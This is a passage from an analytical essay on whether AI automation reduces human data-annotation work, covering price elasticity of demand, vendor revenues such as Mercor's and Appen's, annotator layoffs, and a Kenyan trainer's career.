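Annotators rarely have the authority to make such decisions. On Remotasks, the buyer's engineers decided what counted as clothing, and annotators who disagreed lost access to tasks. In law, a court makes the final decision. Annotators do have authority when a label is supposed to record their own reaction, such as which of two jokes they find funnier. Even then, it matters whom they represent. The six people who labelled the TikTok comments all lived in Germany and were mostly white. Even if they applied the definition of hostility towards immigrants accurately, that would not show that they should be the ones to define it.

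Models and programs can therefore settle many edge cases that depend on knowledge, and the number is growing. Someone has to decide the cases that depend on a policy or a preference, but that may be an engineer, a customer or a judge instead of an annotator. Once the decision is in the guidelines, a model can apply it until a case turns up that the guidelines don't cover.

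## Whether automation shrinks the total amount of annotation work

Even if a model takes over most of the labelling in a project, people can have as much work as before, as long as developers order enough extra labels. The fourth premise of the argument from edge cases is that this happens across annotation as a whole, so that new work makes up for the work AI takes over.

### How much demand has to grow

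The amount of work depends on two things:

human hours = labels demanded × human time per label

Suppose a developer buys a million labels a year. Each takes an annotator 36 seconds and costs the developer 50 cents, so the developer spends $500,000 and annotators work 10,000 hours. The vendor then gets software that drafts the labels, and checking a draft takes 3.6 seconds, 90% less. The vendor cuts its price by 80%, to 10 cents, because it has to pay for the software and keeps some of the saving. A million labels now provide 1,000 hours of work. To keep annotators as busy as before, the developer would have to buy ten million labels a year.

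Whether automation shrinks the total amount of annotation work depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, cutting the price to a fifth multiplies purchases by 5^*e*. For purchases to rise tenfold, *e* must be ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4.

| Price elasticity | Labels bought | Developer's spending | Human hours |
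|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 million | $220,000 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 5 million | $500,000 | 5,000 |
| 1.2 | 6.9 million | $690,000 | 6,900 |
| 1.43 | 10 million | $1 million | 10,000 |
| 2 | 25 million | $2.5 million | 25,000 |

At an elasticity of 1.2, the developer spends 38% more than before, but annotators work 31% fewer hours. If the vendor had passed on the whole saving by cutting its price 90%, an elasticity of 1 would have kept hours level.

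The actual elasticity of demand for annotation is unknown and probably varies by task. Meta's system for training SAM 3 cut human time from 90 to 23 seconds per phrase, so Meta would need almost four times as many labels to keep its annotators equally busy. The system also labelled 39 million images with no human checking, and no increase in demand for labels made this way would create work for annotators.

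Demand for one kind of label also tends to run out. Once a model outlines cars reliably, its developer has little reason to buy more car outlines, however cheap they are. Total hours can therefore stay level only if most of the new work comes from new kinds of task.

### Tasks lost and tasks created

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes two effects of technology on jobs. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The reinstatement effect is the gain in work when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. In annotation, displacement removes jobs drawing boxes around cars, and reinstatement creates jobs writing rubrics.

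New tasks always raise the demand for labour in this theory, but they may not appear as fast as old ones vanish. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects from data on American industries. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to automation displacing workers faster, especially in manufacturing, as well as to new tasks adding less demand for labour and productivity growing more slowly. Their results cover the whole American economy and don't measure annotation, but they are evidence against a general rule that new tasks fully replace old ones.

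Dzieza was more optimistic about the amount of work, though not about its quality, and compared AI with earlier labour-saving inventions. The telephone and the typewriter eliminated much message delivery and handwriting, but they produced so much new correspondence that companies needed many clerks and typists. Typists are a mixed precedent, however, because word processors later eliminated most of their jobs.

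Erik Duhaime, who runs the medical annotation company Centaur Labs, gave Dzieza a similar example. AI did not make radiologists obsolete, although engineers had predicted it would. Duhaime expected it to split up their work. One person might check that the AI receives the right kind of scan, and another might check its findings before a second AI writes the report. These people would help run a hospital's system, as Waymo's remote agents help its cars, so their jobs could multiply even while developers bought fewer labels for training.

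### Two forecasts from 2023

In early 2023 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, predicted on Twitter that AI labs would soon spend as many billions of dollars on human data as on computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the need for data would decrease as AI improved. Wang's company sold human data and would look more valuable if people believed him. Altman's company bought it, and he also had an interest in persuading people that AI would improve quickly.

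Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* appears to support Wang. It compares the total estimated 2024 revenues of the main data vendors with the cost of the computing used to train six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The labels cost about 3.1 times as much.

This comparison counts everything the vendors sold but only the final training run of each model, and developers use far more computing on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of it. If the same share applied to all six models, labels would have cost about 30% as much as the computing, not 310%. Scale AI's revenue that year was about $870 million, less than a fifth of OpenAI's $5 billion.

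Spending on data has grown since, but so has spending on computing. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing to develop its models in 2025. In September 2025, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion over the next twelve months on reinforcement learning environments, which include the simulated workplaces that vendors build for training agents (Epoch AI, citing The Information). That would be about a quarter of its 2025 spending on computing to develop models. But Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and some of the $1 billion would pay programmers rather than annotators.

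Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI computing. Much of that capacity is used to answer users' requests rather than to train models, but a vendor like Mercor, with revenue of about $2 billion a year, is still tiny by comparison.

Wang was therefore right that human data would become a business worth billions, but his prediction that it would catch up with computing has not come true so far. Altman has so far been wrong about the total, if he meant what developers spend, but right about many individual tasks, such as checking outlines. He gave no date, so his forecast could still come true.

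One reason to expect more spending is that free data is running out. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue estimates that there are only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text written by people, and argues that developers are also running short of hard problems for reinforcement learning. Developers will need new material, but models can write some of it.

### Growing and shrinking vendors

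Mercor is the clearest case of growth. It made $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子, and it told investors to expect an annual rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year. In November it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double its valuation in October 2025 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). An undisclosed part of that money went to employees selling their shares. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, two people told Osawa.

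Mercor has grown this much even though Meta, a large customer, stopped working with it after a security breach in March 2026 and hadn't returned by July. Mercor's competitors include Surge AI and the jobs site Handshake, which began recruiting people in 2025 to produce training data.

Appen, an older Australian vendor, shows growth and decline within one company. Its annual revenue fell from $447 million in 2021 to $233 million in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Appen Limited (ASX:APX)* (2026). The figures below come from Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) and *H1 FY26 results* (2026). The 2025 changes exclude a contract that Google ended in 2024.

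| Part of the company | Revenue in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Revenue in first half of 2026 | Change from first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $102.9 million | +75% | $76.2 million | +80% |
| Rest of the world | $127.9 million | −21% | $43.7 million | −27% |
| Total | $230.8 million | +4.5% | $119.9 million | +17% |

Appen attributes the fall outside China to lower volumes of "traditional work", which growth in newer areas such as programming, finance and robotics hadn't yet fully offset. This is the displacement and reinstatement that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, with displacement so far the larger effect. For the company as a whole, Chinese orders for work on language models more than made up for the fall. Their effect on its annotators outside China is less clear. Some of those orders help Chinese companies expand abroad, so part of the work may go to people outside China.

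Several companies laid off annotators in 2025. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) reports that xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, dismissed at least 500 people from its annotation team in September. The company told them it no longer needed most of its general "AI tutors". At about the same time, it announced that it would immediately expand its specialist team tenfold, with experts in fields such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

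More than 200 contractors who rated and rewrote answers from Google's AI products also lost their jobs in 2025, most of them at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. Goreja (2025) reports that some feared they had trained their own replacements. They may be right, but the layoffs alone can't confirm it. Not all such raters were generalists, since a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees had existed since 2023.

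Scale AI lost Google and OpenAI as customers, according to a market summary by AllMind AI. This may not have reduced the total amount of annotation work, because both companies could buy the same work from Scale's rivals.

The reported layoffs add up to a little over 700 people, compared with about 30,000 who work through Mercor in a given week. But layoff figures don't include contractors who lose work when a platform runs out of tasks, which no company has to announce. All ten workers Yang interviewed reported getting less work, which is consistent with the fall in Appen's traditional business.

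### Why revenue is a poor guide to hours

Vendors' revenue has grown partly because their products have become more expensive. Dzieza reported in 2023 that a basic preference comparison sold for about $1, while an expert's rating could cost $50 or more. A vendor that replaced 50 comparisons with one expert rating would keep the same revenue but probably need fewer hours of human work.

Hourly prices differ just as widely. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while Mercor's customers pay an estimated $129. Annual revenue of $2 billion buys about 15.5 million hours at Mercor's price, or roughly 7,500 full-time jobs, but would buy 160 million hours at Sama's price, or about 77,000 jobs.

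A small fall in spending on cheap work can therefore cancel out, in hours, a large rise in spending on expensive work. Appen's annual revenue was $215 million lower in 2025 than in 2021. If its customers had been paying $12.50 an hour for the lost work, the loss would be about 17 million hours a year, slightly more than all the work Mercor was selling in June 2026. Appen's real prices were probably higher, because it also employs raters in rich countries, so the loss of hours was probably smaller. Even though Mercor's revenue was growing by far more than Appen's had fallen, we can't tell from these figures whether the two companies together provide more hours of work than before.

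Some revenue involves no new human work. Appen attributes part of its higher profit in China to sales of ready-made datasets, which it can sell repeatedly after paying annotators once. Mercor can also resell a simulated workplace. Vendors use AI themselves, too. According to Foody, Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

Payments to annotators are a better measure of annotation work than revenue. Appen's gross margin is its revenue minus payments to its "crowd", so its accounts imply that these payments rose from about $65 million in the first half of 2025 to $76 million a year later. The increase could reflect more hours worked or higher hourly pay. Vendors would have to publish hours worked, by task and country, to show which.

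### Joe's later career

The total amount of annotation work may matter little to any one annotator if the tasks move elsewhere. Joe, the Kenyan trainer, earned four times as much running the Remotasks camps in Nairobi as labelling paid, and he trained hundreds of people while demand for the work seemed limitless. After the camps closed he kept teaching online, but he heard from colleagues that the tasks were moving to other countries.

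Joe reasoned that Nairobi still had thousands of people who knew how to annotate, so he rented an office and looked for customers of his own. He found work labelling blueprints for a construction company and pictures of insect-damaged fruit for a farming project. By mid-2023 he had one full-time employee, down from two.

AI developers still needed annotators throughout this period, as the most modest conclusion of the argument from edge cases predicts. The industry was also growing, which is consistent with the stronger conclusion that the total amount of work won't fall. But Joe's work moved elsewhere, so the strongest conclusion, that today's annotators will keep their jobs, was false for him and for many of his students. He blamed companies' freedom to move to places with lower operating costs, and as far as he could tell, automation was not the cause. His story is therefore evidence about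 who gets the work, not about how much work there is.

To get work offered elsewhere, some Kenyan annotators rented proxy servers and bought fake identity documents so they would appear to be in Singapore, the Netherlands or Mississippi. One of them, Victor, earned double the Kenyan rate by pretending to be in Malaysia. Scale suspended the accounts of annotators it caught doing this.

Another Kenyan ran accounts in several countries and used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes, including one that involved rating another chatbot's answers. Each task took him far less time but paid the same, so he kept the saving that would normally go to the vendor or its customer. That can last only until they find out and cut the pay, or use the chatbot themselves.

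### Whether professional work will run out too

Dzieza's 2026 feature suggests that lawyers and chemists may now be in the position of the annotators who drew boxes around objects in images in 2019, with demand that seems limitless because few models have learned their work yet. According to Longreads' summary, the number of people doing data work may keep rising, but each job lasts only until machines can imitate it.

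By Mercor's own count, most occupations still have no tasks covered by public tests of AI agents. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 of these tests with the 18,797 tasks that the US Labor Department lists across 923 occupations. It counts a task as covered if the tests contain at least five matching assignments. Only 924 tasks, or 5%, were covered, and they belonged to 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

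Mercor sells the tests that would fill these gaps, so it gains from making them look large. It admits that the list of 29 tests is incomplete and makes coverage look lower than it is. The list leaves out tests that the best models have already mastered, so some of the "uncovered" tasks may be ones that AI handles well. It also can't include the private data that developers have bought for training.

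As a rough estimate, if covering a task takes 100 examples and an expert needs ten hours to write each one, the 17,873 uncovered tasks would take about 18 million hours. That is only 14 months' work at Mercor's June 2026 rate. If each task took 1,000 examples, the work would last more than 11 years. But models may need far fewer examples, because skills carry over between occupations. A model that has learned from lawyers' examples to draft contracts can probably do much of what a legal secretary does.

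Mercor found that developers tend to start with the occupations that have the largest total wages, and that tests already cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of court clerks'. The remaining occupations generally have smaller total wages and may be worth less to buyers, so annotation work on them may not justify the same hourly rates.

xAI offers an early sign that demand for specialists can also stall. In the first months of 2026 it was recruiting accountants, scientists and even comedians to train Grok, but by June it had paused this hiring, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports. That was less than nine months after it had promised to expand the team tenfold. Unlike its rivals, xAI mostly hired such people directly, so it may have been preparing to use outside vendors instead. A pause at one company is weak evidence about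 the industry, particularly while Mercor was still growing.

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning environments will replace human feedback in some fields, according to 茄子. Once people have built a simulated workplace, an agent can practise in it any number of times, so the human time per attempt falls towards zero. Mercor maintains that experts will remain irreplaceable in complex, high-risk fields such as law. Edwin Chen of Surge told Dzieza in 2023 that people would always have to monitor AI because its weaknesses are so strange. His example, which has since dated, was that GPT-4 couldn't pick out the adjectives in a text.

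Mercor expects the next demand to be for work specific to each company. Adarsh Hiremath, Mercor's other chief executive, told Riley that a model can do well on a public test and fail on the policies and edge cases of a particular business. For example, a model may handle general accounting but get one firm's invoice approvals wrong. Mercor predicts in its fundraising documents that start-ups and large companies will bring in more revenue than AI model developers by 2028, though they still provide less than a tenth of its revenue.

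Teaching models each company's own rules could create far more work than covering each occupation once, because thousands of companies have accountants. But the company's own staff are the ones who know those rules. A company might ask its accountants to correct the model as part of their normal job, and then it wouldn't need to hire annotators.

Professionals may also find it harder than other annotators to switch to other annotation work when their current work ends. Someone who draws boxes around cars can learn to label clothing in a few days, but a chemist who has taught a model most of what she knows would need years of study to gain new expertise to offer.
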